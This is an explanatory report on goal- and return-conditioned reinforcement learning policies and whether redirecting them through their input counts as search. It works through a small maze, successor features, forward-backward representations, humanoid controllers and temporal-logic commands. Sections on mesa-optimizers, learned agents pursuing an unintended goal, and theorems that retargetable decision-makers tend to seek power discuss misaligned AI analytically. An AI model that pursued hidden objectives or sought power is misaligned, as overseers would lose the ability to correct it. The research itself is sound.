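# Goal-conditioned and return-conditioned policies, and whether redirecting them through their input amounts to search

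## Background: agents, rewards and policies that read their goal

A goal-conditioned policy is a decision rule, usually a neural network, that takes as input an agent's current situation and the goal it should reach. If the goal input changes, the same network pursues a different goal without retraining. A return-conditioned policy has a similar form, but its second input is a score, and the network picks actions that went with such scores in its training data. Both come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with agents that act step by step and collect numerical rewards. Robots that follow written instructions and language models that follow prompts look similar to these policies, at least from outside, with a sentence in place of the goal.

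### A maze with twenty cells

A small maze is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Its columns are labelled a to e and its rows 1 to 5, as on a chessboard. Five wall cells form a cross in the middle and divide the rest into four rooms, connected by doorways at c1, a3, e3 and c5.

```
5  .  .  .  .  .
4  .  .  #  .  .
3  .  #  #  #  .
2  .  .  #  .  .
1  .  .  .  .  .
   a  b  c  d  e
```

The agent stands in one of the twenty open cells. Its *state* is everything about the present that affects what can happen next, which here is just the cell it is in. The agent can see its whole state, whereas a robot with a camera usually sees only part. It has four *actions*, a step north, south, east or west, and a step into a wall leaves it where it was. After each action it receives a number called the *reward*, which for now is 1 for entering e1 and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is one run from a starting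 cell until the agent enters e1 or runs out of time.

A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. In this maze, a policy could be a table with twenty rows. When the state is a camera image, there are too many possible states to list in a table, so a neural network computes the probabilities instead.

What the policy should maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Most researchers discount it, so that later rewards count for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, defines the return from step t onwards as

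Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. One can read 1 − γ as the chance that the episode breaks off after any given step, so γ = 0.9 goes with an outlook of roughly ten steps. A *value function* V(s) is the return to expect from state s under some policy, and an action value Q(s,a) is the return to expect after first taking action a there.

If γ = 0.9 and the agent always takes the shortest route, V(d1) = 1, because the next step enters e1. From c1 the reward comes one step later, so V(c1) = 0.9, then V(b1) = 0.81 and V(a1) ≈ 0.73. The values rise towards the goal, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest value will walk straight to it. This depends on the discount. With γ = 0, only the moves into e1 from the two cells beside it have any value. With γ = 1, every move in every cell is worth 1, because the agent can still reach e1 later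 whatever it does now. The values then give no guidance. Murphy makes the same comparison in a corridor of five cells.

### Adding a goal or a return to the input

So far the designer has specified e1 only in the reward, not in the policy's input. Training adjusted the network's weights to increase that reward, and the tendency to go to e1 is now spread across those weights. An owner who wants the agent to go to a5 instead, in the opposite corner, has to change the reward and train again.

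The alternative is to make the goal g an input and write the policy as π(a|s,g). The reward then depends on g as well, and so does the value of a state. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 when the agent's state equals g and 0 otherwise. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced the separate value functions for each goal with a single function V(s,g) of state and goal. They reasoned that goals have as much structure as states do: two neighbouring cells are worth about the same to an agent heading for e1, and a given cell is worth about the same whether the agent is heading for e1 or for a cell next to e1.

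For an agent at a1, with γ = 0.9 and shortest routes from then on, the action values come out as follows.

| Move from a1 | Value with goal e1 | Value with goal a5 |
|---|---|---|
| East | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| North | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| West or south, into the wall | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The agent goes east in one case and north in the other. The two columns have the same weights and state and differ only in g.

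A goal need not specify the whole state. "Any cell in column e" can be a goal, provided there is a test for whether a state satisfies it. Changing the goal leaves the maze as it was. Murphy stresses that this is a smaller change than changing the task in general, which may involve moving the walls.

*Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual training objective, which is the expected discounted return when the goal is drawn from a distribution p(g) and the starting state from another. This average weights each goal by its probability under p(g). A policy can therefore score close to the maximum and still do badly on a rare goal, and the score does not measure performance on goals that have zero probability under p(g).

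A return-conditioned policy, π(a|s,R), takes a desired return R as input, where a goal-conditioned policy takes a goal. Suppose the maze's rewards are changed so that reaching e1 gives 1 and reaching a5 gives 3, with either ending the episode. Each move subtracts 0.1, and there is no discounting. The direct walk from a1 to e1 then has a return of 0.6, and the direct walk to a5 has a return of 2.6. If the training data consist of direct walks, the policy should set off north when given R = 2.6 and east when given R = 0.6, so changing the input again changes which cell the agent heads for.

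The requested return has to be updated at each step to match the *return-to-go*, the reward still to be collected. The usual rule is to subtract each reward as it arrives. After one step north, which gave a reward of −0.1, the request for 2.6 becomes a request for 2.7. According to Murphy, practitioners often start with a high value, such as the largest return in the training data.

However, a desired return specifies a destination less precisely than a cell does. An agent that reaches a5 after twenty-four moves also earns 0.6, so a request for 0.6 alone does not determine where the agent should go, and the policy's choice depends on which episodes were in its data. Adding a time limit can remove the ambiguity, because only the walk to e1 earns 0.6 in four moves. The agent in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (2024) takes both a desired return and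 a number of steps as input. After every action, it subtracts the reward from the desired return and one from the number of steps, which never drops below one.

*RvS* (2021), whose title abbreviates "reinforcement learning via supervised learning", uses the formula π(a|s,ω) for both goals and returns, with ω standing for the outcome. Here, *command* means whatever takes the place of ω, whether a cell, a return, a time limit or a sentence.

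### How such a policy learns

There are two broad ways to train one. *Temporal-difference learning* builds up a value function from single steps. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, it shifts the estimate for s towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for s′:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here η sets the size of the correction. These updates spread value backwards from the goal. Murphy's corridor example uses a version of the rule for action values, with γ = 0.9 and η = 1. The first episode gives the cell next to the goal a value of 1, the second gives the cell before it 0.9, and the third gives the cell before that 0.81. The estimate for s′ may come from a different episode, so the method can in principle join a recorded walk from a1 to e1 with another from e1 to e5 and value a route that no episode followed from end to end.

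Imitation trains a network to predict the action taken in each recorded state, much as one trains a network to label photographs, and doesn't use values. If the input also includes a command, the network learns to predict what the agent did in that state in episodes that reached the commanded goal or earned the commanded return. This kind of training is stable and simple, but small errors carry the agent into states that the recordings don't cover, where it has no examples to copy.

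A second choice concerns where the data come from. An agent that acts while it learns can try the north doorway and find out what lies behind it. *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) describes the *offline* setting, in which the agent must learn π(a|s,g) from a fixed set of previously collected trajectories, without further interaction with the environment. This suits robots and other machines whose mistakes cost money. But if no recorded trajectory goes through a3, the data hold no evidence about what happens there, and the agent cannot check a guess. Murphy names generalisation to states outside the data as the main bottleneck of present offline methods.

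Both settings share a difficulty with rewards that come only at the goal. An untrained agent that wanders will seldom reach the one cell it was sent to, and it learns little from an episode in which every reward is zero. *Hindsight relabelling* addresses this by changing the goal after the episode. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea with a hockey player whose shot passes the net on the right. An ordinary learning algorithm treats the shot as a failure, but one could equally conclude that the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

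Suppose an agent in the maze is sent from a1 to e5 but runs out of time after moving through a1, b1, c1, d1 and d2. The episode fails to reach e5, but it is a successful example of how to reach d2, and it also shows how to get from b1 to d1 or from c1 to d2. Its four steps yield ten such pairs of a cell and a later cell. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the procedure as taking each recorded step, replacing its goal with one the agent achieved later in the episode, and recomputing the reward to match. This is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not where they lead, so a step east from a1 leads to b1 whatever the goal is.

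A toy problem in the same 2017 paper shows how much relabelling can matter. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one of them, and the agent receives −1 at every step until the row matches a random target. At n = 40 there are about a trillion possible rows, so trial and error will practically never produce the target. The learning algorithm that Andrychowicz and colleagues used could solve the problem for up to 13 bits without relabelling, and easily solved it for up to 50 bits with relabelling. Relabelling has since become routine on offline data too. *MSPR* (2026), a method for offline goal-reaching, applies it as part of a standard protocol, with a reward of 0 at the goal and −1 everywhere else.

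Relabelling guarantees only that a route reaches its goal, not that the route is a good one. If the agent had gone north from a1, come back, and only then walked east, the record would contain "north" as a first step towards d2. A learner that imitates the record would copy this detour unless other episodes outweighed it, while one that compares values might learn that going east is quicker.

### Two questions about the input

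If training has worked, the agent walks to whichever cell it receives as g. The first question is whether this makes it a retargetable search, which is roughly a process that looks for actions that would achieve a goal and that can be turned to another goal by changing the input alone. The agent's behaviour in the maze can't settle this, because a process that doesn't search could behave the same way. Twenty cells with nineteen possible destinations each make 380 combinations. A table with 380 lines could store the right move for every one, and a network could in effect memorise that table. Either would make moves as good as those of a program that holds a map and works out a route afresh each time. The table and the program would differ if the maze changed. If the doorway at c1 were blocked, the old table would still send an agent going from a1 towards e1 into the obstruction, whereas the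 program, given the new map, would find the twelve-move detour through the other three doorways.

The second question is how well the agent pursues goals it was not trained on. In an early experiment, Schaul and colleagues trained a value function on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze and found that an agent using it could also reach goals in the fourth. The result is encouraging, but the training had included the fourth room's cells as states, though never as goals, and the function's design let it reuse for goals what it had learned about states. An entirely new room would have been a harder test.

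The two questions are related because we should expect a working search to handle new goals that its map covers, and a memorised table to fail on them. They also matter in practice, because if an agent's aim lies in its input, whoever controls the input can correct a mistaken aim immediately, even mid-episode. Correcting an aim that lies in the weights requires further training with new data or a new reward, and it is uncertain what else that training will change. An agent that takes a goal as input may still have its aim in its weights. For example, if nearly all the training episodes had e1 as their goal, the network may have learned to go to e1 and give g little weight, so it may still head east to e1 when an operator enters a5.

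## What "retargetable" and "search" mean, and how to tell them apart

The lookup table and the route-finding program from the maze make the same moves until someone blocks a doorway, but most people would probably say that only the program searches. Writers on AI safety have tried to turn that intuition into a definition, and they disagree about whether it should depend on the computation inside the system or only on its inputs and outputs. "Retargetable" also has a technical definition, which is much easier to satisfy than the everyday word suggests.

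### An objective inside the system

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimizer* by its internal workings. A system is an optimizer if it searches through a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function, and if that function is "explicitly represented within the system". The paper's example of something that doesn't qualify is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle, as its designer wanted, but runs no algorithm. The optimizer here is the designer, who searched through possible tools for one that would hold water.

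The same separation applies to a trained network. The training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches for weights that score well. The network it produces may or may not be an optimizer too. If it is, Hubinger and colleagues call it a *mesa-optimizer* and call the objective its own search uses the *mesa-objective*. No programmer wrote the mesa-objective, so it can differ from the objective used in training.

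On this definition, a system's behaviour cannot show whether it searches. Any system's behaviour appears to maximise some objective, which Hubinger and colleagues call its *behavioural objective*. The bottle cap's behavioural objective assigns 1 to whatever the cap does and 0 to anything else. The maze table with 380 lines has a more interesting one, reaching g by a short route, but it still contains no search. TreeQN, an agent that Hubinger and colleagues cite, does search. It predicts the states that would follow from various sequences of moves and computes its action values from the resulting tree. TreeQN's designers built the tree in, but a sufficiently flexible network might learn something similar without being designed to.

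A system can search without being retargetable, because the definition doesn't require that anyone can change the objective. For example, a program might hold a map of the maze and look for the shortest route to e1, with e1 fixed in its code. That program is an optimizer by this definition, but no input will send it to a5.

Hubinger and colleagues insist on search because they expect a system that computes its behaviour from an objective to keep pursuing that objective in unfamiliar surroundings, whether or not it is the intended one. They imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might go to the red objects just as skilfully. But they concede in a footnote that they are assuming the link between search and coherent aims, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such aims. As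 far as anyone has shown, a network that does not search could still reliably pursue the wrong goal.

### Goals in, plans out

*What's General-Purpose Search*, a LessWrong post by John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022), defines *general-purpose search* by its inputs and outputs. The process takes in a problem or goal "from a fairly broad range" and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. It need not solve every conceivable problem, and it covers only planning, not gathering information or carrying out the plan. An observer checks whether the search works by evaluating the plan's consequences, but the search itself need not go through possible actions and evaluate each one.

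Wentworth wrote the post because other people kept picturing search as "babble and prune", which means generating whole plans and throwing out the bad ones. People don't plan that way. Someone with a full calendar who needs groceries first looks for a free hour, then picks a shop near where they will be. Choosing the hour rules out a vast number of plans without considering each one. Standard route-finding algorithms such as A* also don't write out many complete routes from Los Angeles to Seattle. A* finds routes to places in between, such as Sacramento, and uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which to extend. One can get this estimate by ignoring some of the problem's constraints, such as the walls of a maze.

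Suppose the doorway at c1 in the maze is shut and the agent at a1 has to reach e1. A* estimates the remaining distance from each cell as if there were no walls, by adding the number of columns and rows to the goal. It adds this estimate to the steps already taken and always extends the partial route with the lowest total. Cell b1 has a total of 1 + 3 = 4, so A* tries east first and finds the doorway blocked. The other two cells of that room, a2 and b2, come next with 6 each, then the north doorway a3 with 8, and from there A* finds the twelve-move route. If the goal is a5 instead, the same code estimates distances to a5.

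Wentworth generalises from cases like this one, arguing that useful shortcuts tend to depend much more on the environment than on the particular goal, so a search can be fast and still accept many goals. Such a search is retargetable in his sense because it can be given a different end point. It can also set end points for itself, by solving Los Angeles to Sacramento as a smaller problem of the same kind, which is partly why he expects training to produce searches of this sort. His other reason is that one general procedure should fit into fewer parameters than a separate routine for every goal.

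Ivan Vendrov, who had argued earlier that training does not select for inner search, commented under the post that the point about shortcuts had changed his view substantially. He did not accept the point about compactness, which the definition doesn't depend on. He argued that if training favoured compact policies, engineers should be able to compress a language model such as GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its parameters, but in practice they managed a factor of about two before performance dropped sharply. Lucius Bushnaq answered that a factor of two is already a lot of slack.

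Oliver Sourbut's objection does go to the definition. In least-squares fitting, one has a table of measurements X and results y, and wants the coefficients b that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. A formula gives the answer outright:

b = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

The least-squares formula takes any suitable data and gives the best possible coefficients. Unless "a fairly broad range" excludes it, inverting this matrix counts as general-purpose search, but Sourbut thinks it is importantly different. He would call the formula a powerful heuristic and keep "search" for algorithms that generate proposals and evaluate them. The evaluation may be brief. A practised person recognises a least-squares problem, recalls the formula, judges that it will do and applies it, without considering any other proposal. Sourbut still counts this as deliberation because the person could have rejected the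 formula, for example if the matrix were too large to invert.

The maze table is a simpler case of the same difficulty. It accepts any of the maze's nineteen goals and returns moves that reach it. Whether it is a general-purpose search depends on whether nineteen goals are a fairly broad range, and the definition doesn't specify how many goals are enough.

Another researcher, Alexander Turner, suggested calling the process "general-purpose planning" instead of "search", since it takes in a goal and produces a plan. He thought "search" brings to mind particular algorithms such as A* and tree search, though he admitted that "planning" also has unwanted associations. Wentworth replied that he wanted people to think of those algorithms, because they don't look like babble and prune either, and he expected human search to differ from it in similar ways. Turner answered that he was again confused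 about what the post was arguing.

A reader asked Wentworth whether something must still generate and test options at the bottom. He replied that generating and testing scales very badly as a problem gains dimensions but works fine once the problem has been reduced to a small one, and that most of the work is in reducing it. This answer is closer to Sourbut's view than Wentworth's definition is. If the algorithms he has in mind compare options at some level, we can look for that comparison, and neither the least-squares formula nor the table contains one.

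### Retargetability as a formal property

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, define retargetability without mentioning plans or search. Let θ be a parameter that configures a decision rule, and let p(X|θ) be the probability that the rule brings about an outcome in the set X. Take two sets of outcomes, A and B. The rule is *simply retargetable* from A to B if there is a single permutation φ, a fixed way of swapping things around in the parameter, such that for every θ

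p(A|θ) > p(B|θ) implies p(A|φ·θ) < p(B|φ·θ).

A single swap turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. In most of their examples, θ is a reward or utility function, and the swap exchanges the rewards of two outcomes. The definition also allows θ to be a policy's goal input.

One of their examples is a rule that reads a whole number from 1 to 6 and picks A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Suppose φ swaps 1 and 4. It turns 1, the only setting that gives A, into 4, which gives B, so the condition holds and the rule is retargetable from A to B. But the rule only checks whether a number equals 1. It has no candidates to compare, no objective to score them by, and no information about what A and B are. Since a system this simple can be retargetable, showing that a policy responds to its input does not show that the policy searches.

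The definition also differs from ordinary usage. It has a direction. The number rule is not retargetable from B to A, because one permutation would have to send all of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 to 1. A rule can also satisfy the definition while ignoring its parameter. Turner and Tadepalli consider a rule that picks one of several outcomes at random. If B contains more outcomes than A, no setting favours A, so there is no case in which the condition could fail, and they call the rule trivially retargetable. By the same reasoning, a maze agent that walks to e1 whatever the operator enters is retargetable from a5 to e1, though an operator would call it impossible to redirect. The "stubborn" rule, which always picks A, fails their test.

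Turner and Tadepalli defined retargetability in order to prove a theorem about power. If n different permutations each turn settings that favour A into settings that favour B, and no two of them ever produce the same setting, then among the rearranged versions of any θ at least n times as many favour B as favour A. For the number rule n is 5, because five numbers give B and one gives A. A simplified Pac-Man game can end in a cherry, an apple or death by a ghost. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways, and a maximiser chooses death in two of them and fruit in four. Staying alive keeps more endings open, which Turner and Tadepalli count as power, so for most settings a retargetable decision-maker seeks power. The result needs retargetability over final outcomes, since retargetability over immediate actions is less worrying, and it needs the rearranged settings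 to be ones the rule allows. Turner and Tadepalli did not see how to apply it to partially observed environments with infinitely many states. "Most" also counts rearrangements, not the settings a designer is likely to choose, and a comment under Turner's forum post *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power* shows that it can be circular, with each of three options beating the next under two settings out of three. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) described Turner and Tadepalli's paper and its predecessor as "irrelevant counting arguments" and regretted the thousands of hours spent on such theorems. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the predecessor's theorem does not show that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. The mathematics is still correct, but we can infer little from it about what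 any particular trained network will do.

### Working at run time or in advance

What A* has and the number rule lacks is work that begins when the goal arrives. A pair of terms from Bayesian statistics captures this. *Direct optimisation* finds a good answer to each problem when the problem comes up, by comparing candidates against the objective. If J(plan; s, g) is the score of a plan in state s with goal g, then a direct optimiser computes

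plan = argmax J(plan; s, g),

or an approximation to it, every time. *Amortised optimisation* learns a map from problems to solutions beforehand. Given a stock of problems x and good solutions y, training looks for the weights w that make the error L between the network's answers and those solutions as small as possible on average:

w = argmin E[L(y, f_w(x))].

Once f_w is trained, solving a new problem takes a single evaluation of it. Training takes a lot of computation, but this is spread over every later use. The approach is called "amortized" by analogy with a loan paid off in instalments.

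A goal-conditioned policy π(a|s,g), used on its own, is amortised. Changing g changes the function's input but not the function itself. Any comparison of good and bad actions happened during training, or was made by the people whose recorded behaviour the policy learned from. An agent with a value function that takes the goal as input is slightly closer to search. At a1 with goal e1, it compares stored value estimates for its four moves at run time and takes the move with the highest. It never works out what would follow a move, so, like the lookup table, it would still go east if someone shut the doorway at c1.

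With more time, a direct optimiser should be able to look further ahead, and it may find a plan unlike anything it has done before. An amortised optimiser should gain nothing from extra time, and its performance in an unfamiliar situation depends on how well its learned function generalises. For example, a chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computation, while a purely learned player has to see a huge number of games first but can then move almost instantly.

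Designers often want the advantages of both. In a comment under Turner's 2024 essay, a researcher who had written about the distinction earlier points out that agents like AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, use learned estimates to start and guide a tree search, and use the results of the search to train the estimates. People seem to mix the two as well, acting by habit in familiar situations and deliberating in new ones. Others who discuss the distinction therefore treat direct and amortised optimisation as two ends of a spectrum rather than as separate categories. That seems right for whole systems, although one can still ask which side each component falls on.

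Mixed systems make it harder to say what the search aims at. In the comments on the same essay, Turner and a commenter disagreed about AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which uses a learned network to score the positions at the edge of its search tree. Turner argued that the system need not directly optimise its reward signal, because the network may have learned to track something that was only correlated with reward in the past, such as capturing pieces. The commenter replied that a tree that grows for long enough reaches the ends of games, where the true reward applies, so errors in the learned estimates stop mattering. Both can be right, because the learned estimates largely decide the move until the tree is deep enough for the rules of the game to decide it.

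A function that looks amortised from outside may still search internally. The best way for a network to map problems to solutions may be to solve each problem afresh, in which case training could produce a direct optimiser inside the network. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of learned optimiser a mesa-optimizer.

### Five checks

None of these sources gives a procedure for testing an actual agent, so the order of the checks below is this report's own, chosen for practicality. The first checks require only running the agent. The last two require the source code or some way of reading the computation inside a network.

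1. Does behaviour change with the input? One holds the state fixed, changes the command and compares the actions. The number rule passes. The maze agent that always walks to e1 fails, even though it meets the formal definition of retargetability.

2. Does the outcome match the request? An agent that goes to a5 when sent to e1, and to e1 when sent to a5, responds to its input perfectly well and fails here. For a return-conditioned policy, the check compares the return requested with the return obtained.

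3. Does this hold for new goals? The tester has to know which goals the training covered. If one deletes the nineteen lines of the maze table that lead to d4, the table has no answer for d4, while the route-finding program needs no line for it. But success with new goals is not yet evidence of search, since the least-squares formula handles data that nobody has seen before.

4. Does the system compare candidate plans at run time? For A* one can read the answer in the code, and for a network somebody has to find the candidates and their scores in its internal activity. A parent program that calls the network many times and keeps the best result also passes, but then the search belongs to the combination. The least-squares formula fails, and so does the agent that ranks four moves by stored values, because it compares moves and not plans.

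5. Does the goal enter that comparison at one place? In A* the goal is a single variable, which both the test for arrival and the distance estimates read. Suppose instead that the estimates were stored in advance for e1, and that someone changed only the test for arrival to a5. From a1 the program would still explore eastwards first, because part of its old aim would remain in the stored numbers. The proposal to correct a trained network by rewriting its internal goal depends on there being one such place to rewrite, and the dispute over whether a prompt retargets a language model turns partly on the same point.

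## Choosing what the input can say

An operator can redirect a policy only towards outcomes that its input can describe. If the maze agent's input is a cell, the operator can enter e1 or a5, but not "e1, without going through c1" or "e1 or a5, whichever is nearer". The designer sets this limit before training by choosing the type of command, and a more capable network does not remove it.

| Command | A request that fits | A request that doesn't |
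|---|---|---|
| Target state or image | Be in e1 | Be in e1 without having crossed c1 |
| Return with a time limit | Earn 0.6 in four moves | Earn it at e1, if another cell pays the same |
| Reward function | e1 is worth 1 and each visit to c1 costs 0.5 | Visit d2 once, then go to e1 |
| Logical formula | d2, then e1, and never c5 | Visit d2 unless it takes too long to be worth it |
| Skill code | Run skill 7 | Any goal, until someone finds out what skill 7 does |
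| Sentence | Almost anything | Whatever the training gave the words no connection to |

Even a target state does not fully specify the task. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, distinguish three meanings of "reach g" in the literature. The agent may earn a reward every time it is at g, only if it is there at exactly step K, or for getting there at any time up to step K. They prove that the best policy can differ between these meanings. For example, if an agent can cross a river by a jump that succeeds 8% of the time or by a slower, reliable bridge, the better choice depends on the meaning and the deadline. In a deterministic environment like the maze, the shortest path is optimal under both the first and the third meaning. In other environments, a designer who trains under one meaning and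 tests under another may blame the network for a problem caused by the change in task.

### Rewards built from a few features

A reward function can express trade-offs between outcomes, but it assigns a number to every state, which makes a long input. One can shorten it by choosing a few features of events in advance and letting the command be a weight for each. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, work with rewards of this form, r = φ·w, where φ lists the features and w the weights. Since w stays the same throughout an episode, it can come out of the sum that defines an action value:

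Q(s,a) = E[φₜ·w + γφₜ₊₁·w + γ²φₜ₊₂·w + …] = E[φₜ + γφₜ₊₁ + γ²φₜ₊₂ + …]·w = ψ(s,a)·w

The vector ψ holds the *successor features*, the expected discounted total of each feature under a given policy. It doesn't depend on w, so an agent that has learned ψ for a policy can compute that policy's value for any new weights by multiplying the two vectors.

Suppose the first feature is 1 when the maze agent enters e1, which ends the episode, and the second is 1 whenever it enters d2 from another cell. The agent stands at d1 and has two stored policies. One steps east into e1, so ψ = (1, 0). The other goes north to d2, then through e2 to e1. It enters d2 immediately and e1 two moves later, so with γ = 0.9 it has ψ = (0.81, 1).

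| Weights on e1 and d2 | Value of going straight to e1 | Value of going through d2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 1 and −0.5 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

To act on new weights, the agent can use *generalised policy improvement*. In each state, it computes the value of every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. If the successor features are accurate, the resulting policy is at least as good as the best stored policy.

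A universal successor features approximator replaces the separate policies with one network, ψ(s,a,z), in which z identifies a policy by the weights it is best for. The designer can choose which policies to compare on a new task. Borsa and colleagues bound the loss by two quantities: the distance from the new task's weights to those of the nearest policy compared, and the error in that policy's predicted features. Comparing only policies from training keeps the error low but may leave a large distance. Setting z to the new task's weights makes the distance zero, but the error then depends on how well the network generalises.

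This is closer to search than ranking moves by a single stored value is, because at run time the agent scores several ways of behaving against the commanded weights. But it still relies on what it learned in advance about where each one leads.

### Any reward function as a command

Weights on two features cannot send the agent to a5. To reach arbitrary cells this way, the designer would need a feature for every cell, and infinitely many in a continuous space. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, avoid choosing features by predicting visits to states. Let M(s,a,s′) be the discounted number of visits to s′ that a policy will make after taking action a in s. The value of the action is then the sum of M(s,a,s′)r(s′) over all s′, for any reward r. A table of M for every policy would be enormous, so they approximate it with two learned vectors of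 length d:

M(s,a,s′) ≈ F(s,a,z)·B(s′)ρ(s′)

Here ρ is the distribution of states in the training data. The *forward* vector F summarises where the agent will go from s, and the *backward* vector B summarises how to reach s′. The network learns both from observed moves by temporal-difference learning, without rewards. The command z is also a vector of length d, and the policy for z takes the action with the highest F(s,a,z)·z.

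When someone supplies a reward function, the program averages it against the backward vectors:

z = E[r(s′)B(s′)]

Substituting the approximation into the sum for the action value gives F(s,a,z)·z. The policy for z maximises this quantity, so it takes the best action according to its own action values in every state. No change could improve such a policy, so it is optimal for r if the approximation is exact.

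The command B(e1) sends the agent to e1. Subtracting a multiple of B(c1) keeps it out of c1 on the way, and B(e1) + B(a5) sends it to whichever of e1 and a5 is nearer. Touati and Ollivier tried commands like these in mazes, on a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pacman, and show example paths that succeed. A policy trained only on target states could not accept such commands. On ordinary target states, their method matched a standard goal-conditioned learner when d was large enough.

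The main limitation is also the length d. The method treats any part of a reward that is uncorrelated with B as zero, and a small d makes nearby states hard to tell apart. With d = 25 in a four-room maze, the agent often stopped right next to its goal. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that an exact representation needs d to be at least the number of state-action pairs, which is 80 in the twenty-cell maze and infinite in a continuous space. With a smaller d, the error in the predicted values is arbitrarily large for some rewards. They also found that training failed to converge in a problem with three states, even after 100,000 updates. F and the policy depend on each other, so updating one changes the target for the other. Their simpler version, which predicts visits only for the policy that collected the data,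 converged, but it is limited to one step of policy improvement.

Some objectives are not sums of rewards. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) gives a case in which the best policy chooses uniformly at random, and the ordinary method may fail to find that policy, whatever reward it is given.

### A humanoid that takes rewards, poses and motions

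Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, trained a simulated human body, Meta Motivo, with forward and backward vectors. In a body this complex, this kind of training alone tends to settle on a few useless behaviours. They therefore added a network that learns to distinguish the agent's movements from about 29 hours of recorded human motion, and trained the policy to produce movements the network could not distinguish from the recordings. One policy then accepts a reward function, a target pose or a motion to follow, each converted into a vector z.

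| Test | Meta Motivo | Larger version | Agents trained for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return on 45 reward functions | 152 | 180 | 250 |
| Success on 50 target poses | 48% | 66% | 98% |
| Success in following 990 unseen motions | 83% | 84% | 94% |

Generality reduces performance here, especially on poses, but it saves time. Tirinzoni and colleagues also ran a planner that used the simulator itself to compare possible movements. The planner earned about 18% more reward than the smaller model, but needed at least 30 minutes for an episode that took the policy 12 seconds, including the time to compute z. Meta Motivo cannot handle objects or navigate, because it senses only its own body, and it does badly at movements on the ground, which are very different from the recordings.

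*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) put a policy of this kind on a real Unitree G1 humanoid robot. Adding the reward for moving backwards to the reward for raised arms made the robot do both. Rewards were less reliable than the other commands. Compared with an idealised version that could sense everything in the simulator, the policy performed 26% worse on rewards, 11% worse on poses and 2% worse on motions. The program estimates z for a reward from a random sample of states, and for one of the two rewards examined closely, a few samples led to very poor behaviour. An operator could therefore enter the same reward twice and get different policies.

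They also strapped a 4 kg weight to the robot's torso and commanded it to stand on one leg. With the usual z, the robot lost its balance within five seconds. A program then tried many values of z in simulation and kept the best. With that z and the same network weights, the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds. This is a search for a better command, but the program around the policy carries it out.

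The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes ScaleBFM, a more recent humanoid controller that returns to direct goal-conditioned training. Hiding different parts of the goal during training lets a single goal-conditioned controller accept several kinds of command.

### Formulas for tasks with an order

Rewards on states cannot express goals that depend on the past. Suppose the operator wants the agent at d1 to visit d2 once and then finish at e1. With a weight of 1 on e1, the detour beats the direct route only if the weight on d2 exceeds 0.19. But above 0.19, stepping in and out of d2 forever earns even more. With a weight of 0.5 on d2, it earns 0.5 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) ≈ 2.63, while visiting once and moving on earns 1.31. No weight makes a single visit the best plan, because the agent's cell does not record whether it has already been to d2.

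Linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, can express the order. It adds operators such as ◊ ("eventually") and □ ("always") to the usual "and" (∧), "or" and "not" (¬). "Reach A, then B, and never C" becomes

◊(A ∧ ◊B) ∧ □¬C

In *LTL2Action*, Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a policy that reads such formulas. Detectors report which events occur at each step. The agent receives a reward of 1 when the events satisfy the formula and −1 when they make it impossible to satisfy. After each step, a program rewrites the formula to leave only what remains to be done, which gives the policy a memory of past events that the state lacks. For example, once A has happened, the policy reads ◊B ∧ □¬C.

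The policy reads the whole remaining formula because taking subtasks one at a time can lead to a dead end. In one of the paper's examples, two rooms each contain a blue square, but one also has a red square and the other a green one, and the doors lock behind the agent. An agent told to go to blue and then green succeeds only half the time if it first looks for any blue square.

The network in LTL2Action has to learn what the logical operators mean. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) uses a program to interpret them instead. The program converts the formula into an automaton, a machine whose state records progress on the task, and lists the paths through it that satisfy the formula. Each path becomes a sequence of events to reach and events to avoid. The policy trains on random sequences of this kind, not on formulas. At test time, a learned value function scores the sequences from the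 agent's current state, and the policy follows the best one.

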